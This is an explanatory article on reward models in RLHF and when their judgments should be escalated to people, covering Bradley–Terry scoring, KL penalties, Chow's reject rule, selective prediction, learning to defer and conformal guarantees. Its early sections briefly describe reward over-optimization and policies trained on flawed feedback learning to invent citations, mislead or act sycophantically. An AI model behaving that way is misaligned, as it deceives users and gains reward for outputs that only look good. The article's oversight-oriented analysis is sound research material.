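# When a reward model should hand a judgment to people: selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal guarantees

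## What does it mean for a reward model to hand a judgment to people?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's outputs in place of a person. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems. People compare a limited number of outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model using these predictions, which cost much less than new human judgments.

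Some of a reward model's predictions are wrong, so a developer can use the model for some judgments and send the rest to people. Sending a judgment to a person is called escalation, and a judgment that the reward model makes itself is called an accepted judgment.

### From human comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, a developer collects two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the reward.

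To connect these numbers with the human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is the strength of A divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert derives the usual form by writing each strength as e raised to the power of the reward, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A:

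P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, a gap of 2 about 88 percent and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, while the same gap in the wrong direction adds 1.31, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

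Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the constant may vary from one prompt to the next, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. A developer therefore can't compare a reward of 4 on one prompt with a reward of 2 on another to learn which response is better or which judgment is safer. But the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is the reward model's estimate of how reliably a person would choose the higher-scoring one.

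That estimate can be badly off. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small changes in content without being misled by style. Xu, Lu and colleagues report that one of the best reward models of the time ranked 46.6 percent of pairs correctly on the hard part of the test, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some other reward models read both responses together and output a preference directly. Developers also prompt general-purpose language models to judge responses, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge. All of these designs stand in for a person, so for each, developers face the question of when to escalate to a person.

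### Training and selecting against the score

The language model under training is the policy, which one can think of as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It begins as a copy of the reference policy, most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Developers then adjust the policy to maximize the following quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

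The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. To estimate it, a developer samples responses from the policy, takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference policy, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

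According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use this penalty. It is meant to prevent over-optimization, in which the policy earns more reward while its outputs get worse. Typical symptoms are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in a wildly incorrect answer.

The penalty restrains all movement away from the reference policy equally, whether or not the reward behind it is correct. The policy that maximizes the objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model mistakenly scores the worse one half a point higher. The worse response becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the better one when β = 1, and about 148 times as likely when β = 0.1. *AI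 Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the same warning in general terms, that policy optimization can magnify errors that look minor during reward learning.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model in a similar way, but without any training. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives the one that scored 0.7. Lambert notes that this does not change the underlying model, although one can still measure the KL divergence between the selected outputs and those of another policy.

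The selection can favour errors too. Suppose 2 percent of the reference policy's responses contain a flaw, and the reward model always scores those responses above the rest. With n = 16, about 28 percent of the selected responses contain the flaw, and with n = 64, about 73 percent do.

### A wrong judgment in training

In RLHF, a reward model's mistake can affect the policy's answers to many other prompts, because its judgments are used to update the policy. When an ordinary classifier gets a case wrong, the damage is often limited to that case.

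Xu, Lu and colleagues use a common type of update in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt. Each response receives an "advantage", equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others, and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, the policy might answer a medical question with one fluent response that cites a nonexistent study and one plainer response that is correct. If the reward model mistakenly gives the first 1.5 and the second 0.5, their advantages are +1 and −1. The update then makes the policy more likely to invent a citation and less likely to give the correct answer.

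If a person had judged the pair and caught the false citation, the signs would have been reversed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider danger that training on unreliable feedback can favour behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This danger also exists when the unreliable feedback comes from people.

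### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule needs a score, a threshold and a destination. The score ranks the reward model's judgments by how much confidence they deserve, and any judgment that scores below the threshold goes to the destination, the person or system that decides instead. A simple rule could use the size of the reward gap as the score and set the threshold at 2. The reward model would then decide only the pairs where it gives one response at least an 88 percent chance of being preferred, and a paid annotator would decide the rest.

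Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a rule of this kind on fact-checking. They built an AI rater that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate. They sampled its verdict 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted samples. They then took the majority verdict and used the share of samples that agreed with it as the score. With the threshold at 0.62, people rated 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and the AI verdict stood for the other 1,638.

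A reward model can hand a judgment to another model instead of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model that also estimates how unfamiliar a pair is relative to its training data. When this uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to a stronger language model that reasons at length before judging. The same rule could send those pairs to a person, though the cost and the pattern of mistakes would differ.

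Three lines of research bear on how to choose these parts. One, selective prediction, concerns which cases a model should decide at all. The model abstains when its confidence is low, to make fewer errors on the cases it keeps. This idea was already about sixty years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in businesses, treats the choice between accepting and escalating as an instance of selective prediction.

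A reward model's low confidence does not show that a person would do better, since people may find the same pair just as hard. Learning to defer compares how likely the model and the person are to be right on a given case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) presents it as a generalization of earlier methods, in which the system incurred a penalty for declining to judge a case instead of passing it to a human expert.

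Conformal methods let a developer set a threshold so that the error rate provably stays below a chosen level. They use a calibration set of human-labelled examples kept out of training. The guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, provided that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines such a guarantee with abstention.

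### Two meanings of coverage, and two error rates

The word "coverage" has two meanings in these literatures, and Xu, Guo and Wei use both in a single paper. In selective prediction, coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, or the acceptance rate. In conformal prediction, the model outputs a set of possible labels, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. Set coverage is a clearer name for that probability.

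For a pair of responses A and B, a conformal method might output {A}, {B} or {A, B}. A method that always outputs {A, B} has 100 percent set coverage but never chooses a response.

Suppose a reward model compares 1,000 pairs, accepts 400 of its own judgments and escalates the other 600 to people. People then carefully label all 1,000 pairs and find that 20 of the 400 accepted judgments are wrong.

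- The acceptance rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent.
- The selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted judgments, is 20 out of 400, or 5 percent.
- The joint error rate, which is the share of all judgments that are both accepted and wrong, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2 percent. It equals the selective risk multiplied by the acceptance rate.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the joint error rate "generalized risk" in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, and Kuboyama (2026) calls it "accepted-error mass" in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*.

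We can also compute set coverage for this example by writing each escalated pair as the set {A, B} and each accepted judgment as a set containing only the chosen response. The set misses the right answer only in the 20 accepted errors, so set coverage is 98 percent. In selective prediction, "coverage" means the share of pairs the model judges itself, which is 40 percent here.

A guarantee of 95 percent set coverage can allow a much higher error rate among the judgments a reward model accepts. Suppose the model accepts 400 of 1,000 pairs and returns {A, B} for the other 600. The guarantee would permit 50 misses in the 1,000 pairs. Since {A, B} can never miss, all 50 would fall among the 400 accepted judgments, for a selective risk of 12.5 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) cautions more generally that coverage on selected cases may be far below the nominal rate.

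The two error rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the developer tightens the threshold until the reward model accepts only its 50 most confident judgments, and 5 of these are wrong because the reward model scores a certain style much too highly. The joint error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, while the selective risk rises from 5 percent to 10 percent. Tightening the threshold can raise the selective risk but never the joint error rate.

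Traub and colleagues recommend using the selective risk to inform a patient whose case the system has already accepted, and the joint rate to assess the system over every case it receives. In RLHF, which figure is relevant depends partly on what happens to the escalated pairs. If people label all 600 and the developer trains on the full 1,000, the reward model has mislabeled 2 percent of the comparisons, and any mistakes people make add to that. If the developer discards the 600 to save money, 5 percent of the remaining comparisons are wrong.

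### Yesterday's threshold

All of these figures describe the pairs that people labelled, which came from the reference policy. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, for instance, assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Training changes the policy so that it produces different responses that the reward model scores more highly, and some of them will score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Xu, Lu and colleagues found consistently higher uncertainty on test sets that differed from their training data, so a good confidence score may detect part of this change. But a threshold that kept the selective risk at 5 percent on earlier outputs is not guaranteed to keep it there after the policy changes.

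## When should a reward model decline to judge?

The earlier example of an escalation rule used a reward gap of 2 as its threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong judgment is than declining to judge. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out this dependence in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and rejecting an ambiguous character could do less harm than misreading it. Chow returned to the problem in 1970, and Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

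### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong judgment costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and declining to judge costs c. If the likelier answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average, while declining always costs c. Answering is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is less than c, which gives the rule:

decline when p < 1 − c

Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of c = 0.2. If the system's preferred answer has a probability p of 85 percent of being right, it should answer, because the expected penalty of 0.15 is below 0.2. If p is 70 percent, the expected penalty is 0.3, so it should decline. In a choice between two answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50 percent, so the system should never decline if c is 0.5 or more.

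Chow's own version assigns a loss of w_m to a misread character, w_r to a rejected one and w_c to a correctly read one. The threshold is then (w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c), which becomes 1 − c when w_m = 1, w_r = c and w_c = 0.

Chow also considered a machine that may reject only a fixed share of characters and should make as few errors as possible on the rest. The best policy is again to reject the characters whose most likely reading has the lowest probability. If the machine instead rejected a character it had a 90 percent chance of reading correctly and accepted one with a 70 percent chance, swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors by 0.2 without changing the number of rejections.

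### The threshold as a reward gap

Chow's proof holds for any number of possible characters, so it carries over to a reward model if we treat each comparison as a choice between two labels, "A is better" and "B is better". Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, applied the rule to such two-way decisions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the likelier label has probability σ(|r(A) − r(B)|). Setting this equal to 1 − c and solving for the gap gives:

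accept when |r(A) − r(B)| > ln((1 − c) / c)

The threshold is 1.39 for c = 0.2, 2.94 for c = 0.05 and 4.60 for c = 0.01. A threshold of 2 is right when c is about 0.12, which means an error is roughly eight times as bad as an escalation.

A developer can estimate the penalty for an escalation from annotators' pay, the delay and annotators' mistakes. The penalty for an error is harder to estimate, because in RLHF its effects spread to other prompts. Chow's fixed-share version avoids this problem because it needs no value for c. A developer who can afford 300 human labels for every 1,000 pairs escalates the 300 with the smallest gaps.

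### The risk–acceptance curve

Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate and usually the selective risk. A risk–acceptance curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The table gives four points on the curve of an imaginary reward model that ranks 800 of 1,000 labelled pairs correctly.

| Smallest gap accepted | Pairs accepted | Wrong | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
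| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 700 | 91 | 70% | 13% |
| 2 | 500 | 40 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 200 | 6 | 20% | 3% |

Chow's c limits the error probability of each accepted pair, whereas selective risk is the average error rate over all accepted pairs. With c = 0.2, a threshold of 1 is too low, even though its selective risk is only 13 percent. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 200 pairs, of which 51, or 25.5 percent, are wrong, so accepting them gives a higher loss than declining them all.

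Chow's 1970 paper shows how to compute the error rate without checking any answers. Suppose a developer lowers the required probability from 90 to 80 percent and the reward model accepts another 100 pairs. Each has a 10 to 20 percent chance of error, so the change should add 10 to 20 errors. Adding up many small steps like this gives the expected number of errors at any threshold. Chow valued the method because finding real errors usually took human inspection, while a machine could easily count its own rejections.

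The method works only if the probabilities are right. Chow suggested testing the underlying model by comparing the predicted curve with a measured one. The reward model that ranked 46.6 percent of the hard RM-Bench pairs correctly fails this test. The Bradley–Terry formula always gives the higher-scoring response a probability of at least 50 percent, so the predicted accuracy on any set of pairs can't be as low as the 46.6 percent measured here.

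Later work treated the classifier and its confidence score as separate functions and called the pair a selective classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener published a formal account for noise-free data in 2010. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) write in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a learner in that setting can approach the ideal curve as it gets more data, if the correct classifier is among those it can learn. Human preferences aren't noise-free, because people disagree. Wiener and El-Yaniv dropped both conditions in 2011, but they compared the learner with the best classifier available to it, which may fall well short of the ideal.

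Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks that were already trained, using scores such as the highest output probability to decide when to abstain. They used a finite labelled sample to bound the error rate on accepted cases.

### True probabilities and good rankings

Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8. But the developer needs to know which side of 0.8 each case falls on, and estimation errors can put a case on the wrong side. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

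Some estimation errors are easy to correct. Suppose a reward model's gaps are all twice as large as they should be. A gap of 1.39 should mean an 80 percent chance of being right, but the true chance is only 67 percent. A developer who applies Chow's threshold for c = 0.2 will accept many pairs that should go to people. With enough labelled pairs, the developer can find that errors fall to 20 percent at a gap of about 2.77, and move the threshold there. The reward model will then accept exactly the pairs that a perfectly calibrated version would accept at 1.39.

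A threshold chosen in this way needs only a score that ranks judgments by how likely they are to be correct. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the best ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that the classifier's answer is correct and that it is wrong. The best score is how common an input is among those the classifier gets right, divided by how common it is among those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject a given share of the correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

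For example, a reward model that is right on 80 percent of pairs has odds of 4 to 1 of being correct. If a certain kind of pair is three times as common among its correct judgments as among its wrong ones, the odds for that kind are 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 percent. Heng and Soh note that any increasing function of this ratio works just as well, since it ranks the pairs in the same order.

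Other estimation errors do change the order. Suppose that at a gap of 2 a reward model is right 95 percent of the time when it prefers the shorter response, but only 70 percent of the time when it prefers the longer one. With c = 0.2, the developer should accept the judgments that favour the shorter response and escalate the others, which no single threshold on the gap can do. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class. In a comparison the classes would be the labels A and B, which often reflect only the order in which the responses appear, so a developer would do better to set separate thresholds based on a property such as whether the preferred response is the shorter or the longer one.

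### How far a real classifier falls short

An ideal selective classifier would accept all its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. If it is right on 80 percent of cases, it could accept up to 80 percent of them without error. If it accepted 90 percent, its accuracy on those cases would be 80/90, or about 89 percent. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the real accuracy the selective-classification gap. When the reward model in the table accepts 50 percent of pairs, it is right on 92 percent of them. The ideal is 100 percent, so its gap there is 8 percentage points.

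They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- **Noise:** the average chance, over the accepted cases, that even the best possible judge would be wrong.
- **Approximation:** how far the classifier's answers on those cases fall short of the best possible judge's.
- **Ranking:** the accuracy lost because the confidence score picks the wrong cases to accept.
- **Sampling:** the uncertainty from measuring on n labelled cases, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
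- **Everything else:** mainly imperfect training and differences between the training data and the new cases.

Suppose a reward model always chooses the response that most people prefer. On 500 easy pairs, 95 percent of people agree with its choice, and on 500 hard pairs, 65 percent do, so its overall accuracy is 80 percent. If it accepts only the easy pairs, its accuracy on the accepted pairs is 95 percent. If a faulty confidence score leads it to accept 400 easy pairs and 100 hard ones instead, that accuracy falls to 89 percent, so the ranking term is 6 points.

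The ideal accuracy at this acceptance rate is 100 percent, so the total gap is 11 points. The noise term alone is 11 points, because people disagree with the best choice on 5 percent of the easy pairs and 35 percent of the hard ones. Noise and ranking together come to 17 points. Because the terms overlap, a developer can't treat them as shares of the gap. They are more useful as a list of causes to investigate.

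Rabanser and Papernot mostly tested image classifiers, but they also tested Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 59.6 percent of questions correctly and the 12-billion-parameter model answered 74.5 percent. The area between the real and ideal curves was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for the larger one. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the quarter of questions rated easiest and 0.316 on the quarter rated noisiest.

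They attribute this contrast to noise, and its direction is consistent with their bound. But they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, and exam questions have fixed answers. The quarter they treat as noisiest may therefore include many questions that an expert would find clear and the model got wrong.

### Why temperature scaling leaves the gap open

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should be right on 80 percent of the judgments to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent. Temperature scaling is the most common way to calibrate a trained classifier. The developer divides the classifier's raw scores by a number T, chosen using labelled data, before converting them into probabilities. For a reward model comparing two responses, this replaces σ(gap) with σ(gap / T).

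In the example with doubled gaps, T = 2 corrects every probability, and Chow's threshold of 1.39 then works as intended. Halving every gap keeps the pairs in the same order, so at any given acceptance rate the reward model accepts the same pairs and makes the same errors as before. Temperature scaling can therefore help a developer find the right point on the risk–acceptance curve, but it doesn't change the curve.

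With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can occasionally change how cases rank by the probability of their top answer. Rabanser and Papernot compare one case with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 to another with scores of 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, the top answers have probabilities of 57.6 and 51.2 percent, so the first case ranks higher. At T = 3, the probabilities are 41.1 and 42.8 percent, so the second ranks higher. This could matter for a judge that picks the best of several responses, though such reversals require an unusual combination of scores.

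The experiments agree with the theory. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three different networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Averaging can change the order of cases because the networks tend to disagree more on some inputs than on others.

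Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to check whether a confidence score can be improved. They trained a small second network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal representation of each image. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, this network predicted mistakes little better than the classifier's own confidence did. On CIFAR-100, it did substantially better than the confidence of a standard network, with or without temperature scaling. Neither they nor Heng and Soh tested reward models, but a developer could run the same check on pairs that people have labelled. If the second network predicts the reward model's errors better than the reward gap does, its output would make a better escalation score.

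### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward model may give a probability near 50 percent because people disagree about the pair, or because it has seen too few similar pairs to know what people would choose. More training data could remove only the second kind of uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic or reducible. They call the first kind aleatoric or irreducible.

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer a funny wedding toast to a sentimental one, and a reward model trained on many similar pairs gives the funny toast a lead of 0.2, which correctly translates into 55 percent. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the model would decline to judge, and the developer might then ask one annotator. That annotator's choice would match the next person's choice only 50.5 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Always choosing the funny toast would match it 55 percent of the time, so the developer would have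 paid for a worse prediction. It would be better to train on the 55 percent figure itself or leave the pair out. If the choice matters, the developer could also decide whose taste the model should follow.

Another pair of answers might concern the dose of a rarely used drug. The reward model was trained on almost no similar examples and again scores the two answers 0.2 apart, but 98 percent of pharmacists would choose the same one. Asking a pharmacist raises the chance of a correct label from about 55 to 98 percent, and adding that label to the training data may improve later judgments about similar questions.

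Chow's rule treats the two pairs identically, because it depends only on the probability and assumes the same penalty for declining in every case. A developer can tell them apart by asking several people to judge each pair, and Rabanser and Papernot recommend such repeated labels for estimating noise. If five pharmacists agree, the reward model's uncertainty probably came from its own limitations. Repeated labels are too expensive to collect for every pair, but a developer could collect them for a sample to learn which kinds of prompt divide people.

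Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It computes a raw preference score g and a number u that starts at 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. The estimated reward difference is g divided by u. If g is 2, a familiar pair with u = 1 has a difference of 2, which gives a preference probability of 88 percent, while an unfamiliar pair with u = 2 has a difference of 1, which gives 73 percent. The escalation rule uses only u, because a stronger judge may do better on an unfamiliar pair but can do little about real disagreement. Accuracy fell as u rose on both benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

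### What reward differences can't reveal

The reward gap is 0.2 for both the toasts and the drug doses, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The gap can also be large on an unfamiliar pair, where the reward model has little basis for any preference.

A common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their rewards differ. This can mislead if each model scores one response at a time, because adding a constant to all of a model's rewards for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them. Suppose three models give response A rewards of 1, 4 and 7, and give response B 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5. The rewards for A vary widely, yet every model scores A higher than B by 0.5. If all three models instead give A a reward of 2 but give B 0.5, 2 and 3.5, the rewards for A are identical, but one model scores A higher, one scores them equally and one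 scores B higher. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a model that judges pairs directly. With ordinary reward models, a developer can remove the constant by subtracting one response's reward from the other's within each model, then measure how much these differences vary across models.

Even a good measure of unfamiliarity will miss some errors. If annotators often preferred longer responses in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, even on pairs that closely resemble its training data. The gap may be large and u close to 1. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons may all make the same mistake, so they won't disagree. To find such errors, the developer needs people to label some of the pairs the reward model would have accepted.

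## When is a person the better judge?

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every judgment a machine declines to make. If a person then judges the case, the penalty should depend partly on how likely that person is to be wrong, which can vary a lot from case to case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a model to account for this, and called the approach learning to defer.

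Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so if it abstained whenever it was unsure, it would pass these on. But if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the patient is better off with the model's answer.

### The deferral rule

Suppose an error costs 1, whoever makes it. On a given input, the model's preferred answer has probability p(model) of being right, so using it costs 1 − p(model) on average. Asking a person costs 1 − p(person), plus whatever the developer pays in money and delay. Asking is cheaper when 1 − p(person) + cost of asking is less than 1 − p(model), which gives the rule:

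escalate when p(person) − cost of asking > p(model)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule is optimal when asking a person carries no penalty, and note that a penalty is easy to add to the analysis. The rule picks the option with the lower expected loss on every input, so no other rule using the same information can have a lower average loss.

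It can disagree with plain abstention in both directions. Take a reward model that abstains when its probability of being right is below 0.8:

- On one pair, the reward model has a 70 percent chance of being right and a person has a 65 percent chance. Abstention escalates the pair, because 0.70 is below 0.8. The deferral rule keeps it, even if the person works for free.
- On another pair, the reward model's chance is 85 percent, the person's is 97 percent and asking costs 0.05. Abstention accepts the reward model's judgment. The deferral rule escalates, because 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92, and the expected cost falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

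The two rules agree on every pair if the person is equally accurate on all of them. If the person is right 85 percent of the time and declining adds a penalty of 0.05, the expected loss from declining is always 0.20, so Chow's threshold of 0.8 is correct. Madras and colleagues prove this equivalence for any person whose expected loss is constant.

A person who is less accurate than the model on average can still be worth asking. Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. They simulated a human decision-maker who had extra information about each defendant, then flipped 30 percent of the simulated answers for defendants younger than average. The simulated person was less accurate than the model overall. The model learned to defer more often on older defendants, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone.

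### Why the rule needs a substitute loss

Nobody knows the two probabilities in advance, so a developer has to learn the rule from past cases. Each case needs an input, the correct label and the person's answer. The obvious goal is to minimize the total number of errors, counting only the answer of the judge who decides each case.

Standard training methods can't minimize this number directly. They make small changes to a network and check whether the loss falls, but the number of errors changes only when a decision flips. If a reward model scores the wrong response 0.3 higher than the right one, reducing the gap to 0.2 is progress, but the error count stays the same.

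Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. A surrogate is consistent if pushing it to its minimum also pushes the true loss to its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate for deferral with any number of labels. They give the classifier one additional output, for deferring. In a comparison of two responses, the network would produce three numbers, g(A), g(B) and g(defer), and convert them into shares that sum to one:

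share of A = e^g(A) / (e^g(A) + e^g(B) + e^g(defer))

The other two shares have the same form. The loss on one labelled case is:

loss = −log(share of the correct label) − [person was right] × log(share of defer)

The first term is the standard classification loss, which falls as the share of the correct label rises. The bracket in the second term equals 1 if the person's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When the person was right, raising the share of "defer" also lowers the loss, so training divides share between "defer" and the correct label. When the person was wrong, the second term is zero, and training moves share away from "defer". After training, the system escalates whenever "defer" has the largest share.

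Averaging the loss over many cases that look the same to the network shows why this recovers the deferral rule. The average weights the logarithm of each label's share by the probability that the label is correct, and the logarithm of the deferral share by p(person). It is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights, which add up to 1 + p(person). For the pair with probabilities of 70 and 65 percent, the best shares are 0.42 for the preferred response, 0.18 for the other one and 0.39 for "defer", so the model decides. For the pair with 85 and 97 percent, the best shares are 0.43, 0.08 and 0.49, so the person decides.

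These figures leave out the cost of asking a person. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss includes it by weighting each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost. With a cost of 0.05 for asking, the average weights for the second pair are about 0.85, 0.15 and 0.92, and "defer" still wins.

Consistency is a limited guarantee because, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out, it assumes training can choose among all possible functions, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. Later work showed that under this restriction, minimizing Mozannar and Sontag's loss may not find a network that makes no errors together with the person, even if one exists. Mao and colleagues construct losses that avoid this failure, including for several experts.

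### Training together or separately

One-stage training fits the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can concentrate on the cases that people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of data that a simple classifier can't fit at the same time. If the person is always right about the larger group, joint training can leave that group to the person and fit the classifier to the smaller one, whereas a classifier trained alone will compromise between the groups and fit neither well.

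They also compared the approaches on CIFAR-10, using a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten image categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system reached 70.12 percent accuracy. Another system trained one network to classify images and a second to predict whether the expert would be right, then compared their confidence. It reached 62.33 percent.

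This specialization could be a disadvantage for a reward model. If the model stops learning about pairs that people judge well, its scores on those pairs will be poor, and the developer can't rely on them when annotators are unavailable. One-stage training also needs a network that reads both responses together, because whether the model or a person is the better judge depends on the pair.

Two-stage training leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second network, the router, to choose between it and the person. The developer trains the router on past pairs for which it is known whether each judge was right. The router gives each judge a probability. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses a common loss that multiplies each judge's −log(probability) by 1 minus that judge's penalty on the pair, then adds the results. If an error has a penalty of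 1 and asking the person has none, a pair that only the person judged correctly moves the router towards the person. A pair that both judged correctly moves the router towards equal probabilities, and a pair that both got wrong has no effect.

When annotators change, the developer can retrain the router without modifying the reward model. Mao and colleagues prove their strongest two-stage guarantees for two judges, which covers one reward model and one person. With more than two judges, they need further assumptions.

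### Choosing among several people

When several judges are available, the best choice is the one whose probability of being right, minus its cost, is highest. Suppose a reward model has a 70 percent chance of correctly judging a pair of answers about drug doses, at no extra cost. An ordinary annotator has a 75 percent chance and costs 0.02, and a pharmacist has a 98 percent chance and costs 0.20. Subtracting the costs gives 0.70, 0.73 and 0.78, so the pharmacist should judge the pair. If the pair is instead about the tone of an email, and the pharmacist's chance drops to 76 percent while the others stay the same, the pharmacist's value falls to 0.56 and the annotator becomes the best choice.

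Learning these differences takes many labels from each person, but a developer who has too few can predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with CIFAR10H, which contains about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images. They simulated an average annotator from these labels and trained a network on 5,000 of the images to predict when the annotator would be wrong. They used its predictions in place of the missing labels for 50,000 other images. The resulting system was right 96.29 percent of the time, compared with 95.22 percent for the simulated annotator alone and 95.09 percent for the method that compares separate confidence scores.

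*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) presents a way to defer to experts without training a deferral rule. A conformal method produces a set of plausible labels for each input. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it. If it contains several, such as melanoma and a harmless mole, the system asks the expert who has most accurately told those labels apart in the past.

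On CIFAR10-H, this approach used 1,500 labels per expert, compared with 50,000 for the trained methods, and came within 0.29 percentage points of the most accurate method on average. Bary and colleagues report that it needed up to 91.3 percent fewer labels to match a leading trained method that starts from scratch. Their estimates imply about 87 percent fewer if the trained method starts from an already trained classifier.

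The method is less useful when there are only two labels. For a pair of responses, an uncertain set always contains both A and B, so the method can compare people only by their overall accuracy. To make use of specialists, a developer would have to measure accuracy separately for medical prompts, coding prompts and so on. The method also escalates every uncertain case without checking that the expert would do better than the model, so it would escalate the pair on which the reward model has a 70 percent chance of being right and the person only 65 percent.

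DeSalvo and colleagues keep the trained router but ask experts fewer questions during training. Their algorithm keeps only the routing rules that have performed nearly as well as the best one so far. For each training case, it picks one expert at random, then queries that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree. To keep the averages correct, it gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be collected. With two experts, for example, each has a one-in-two chance of being picked. If the chance of a query is then one in four, the answer has a one-in-eight chance of being collected, so it counts eight times.

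Across ten datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries. Asking at most one of two experts per case already halves the number of queries, so choosing when to ask accounts for a smaller part of the saving. The experts were simulated, and each was perfect on one category and guessed on the others.

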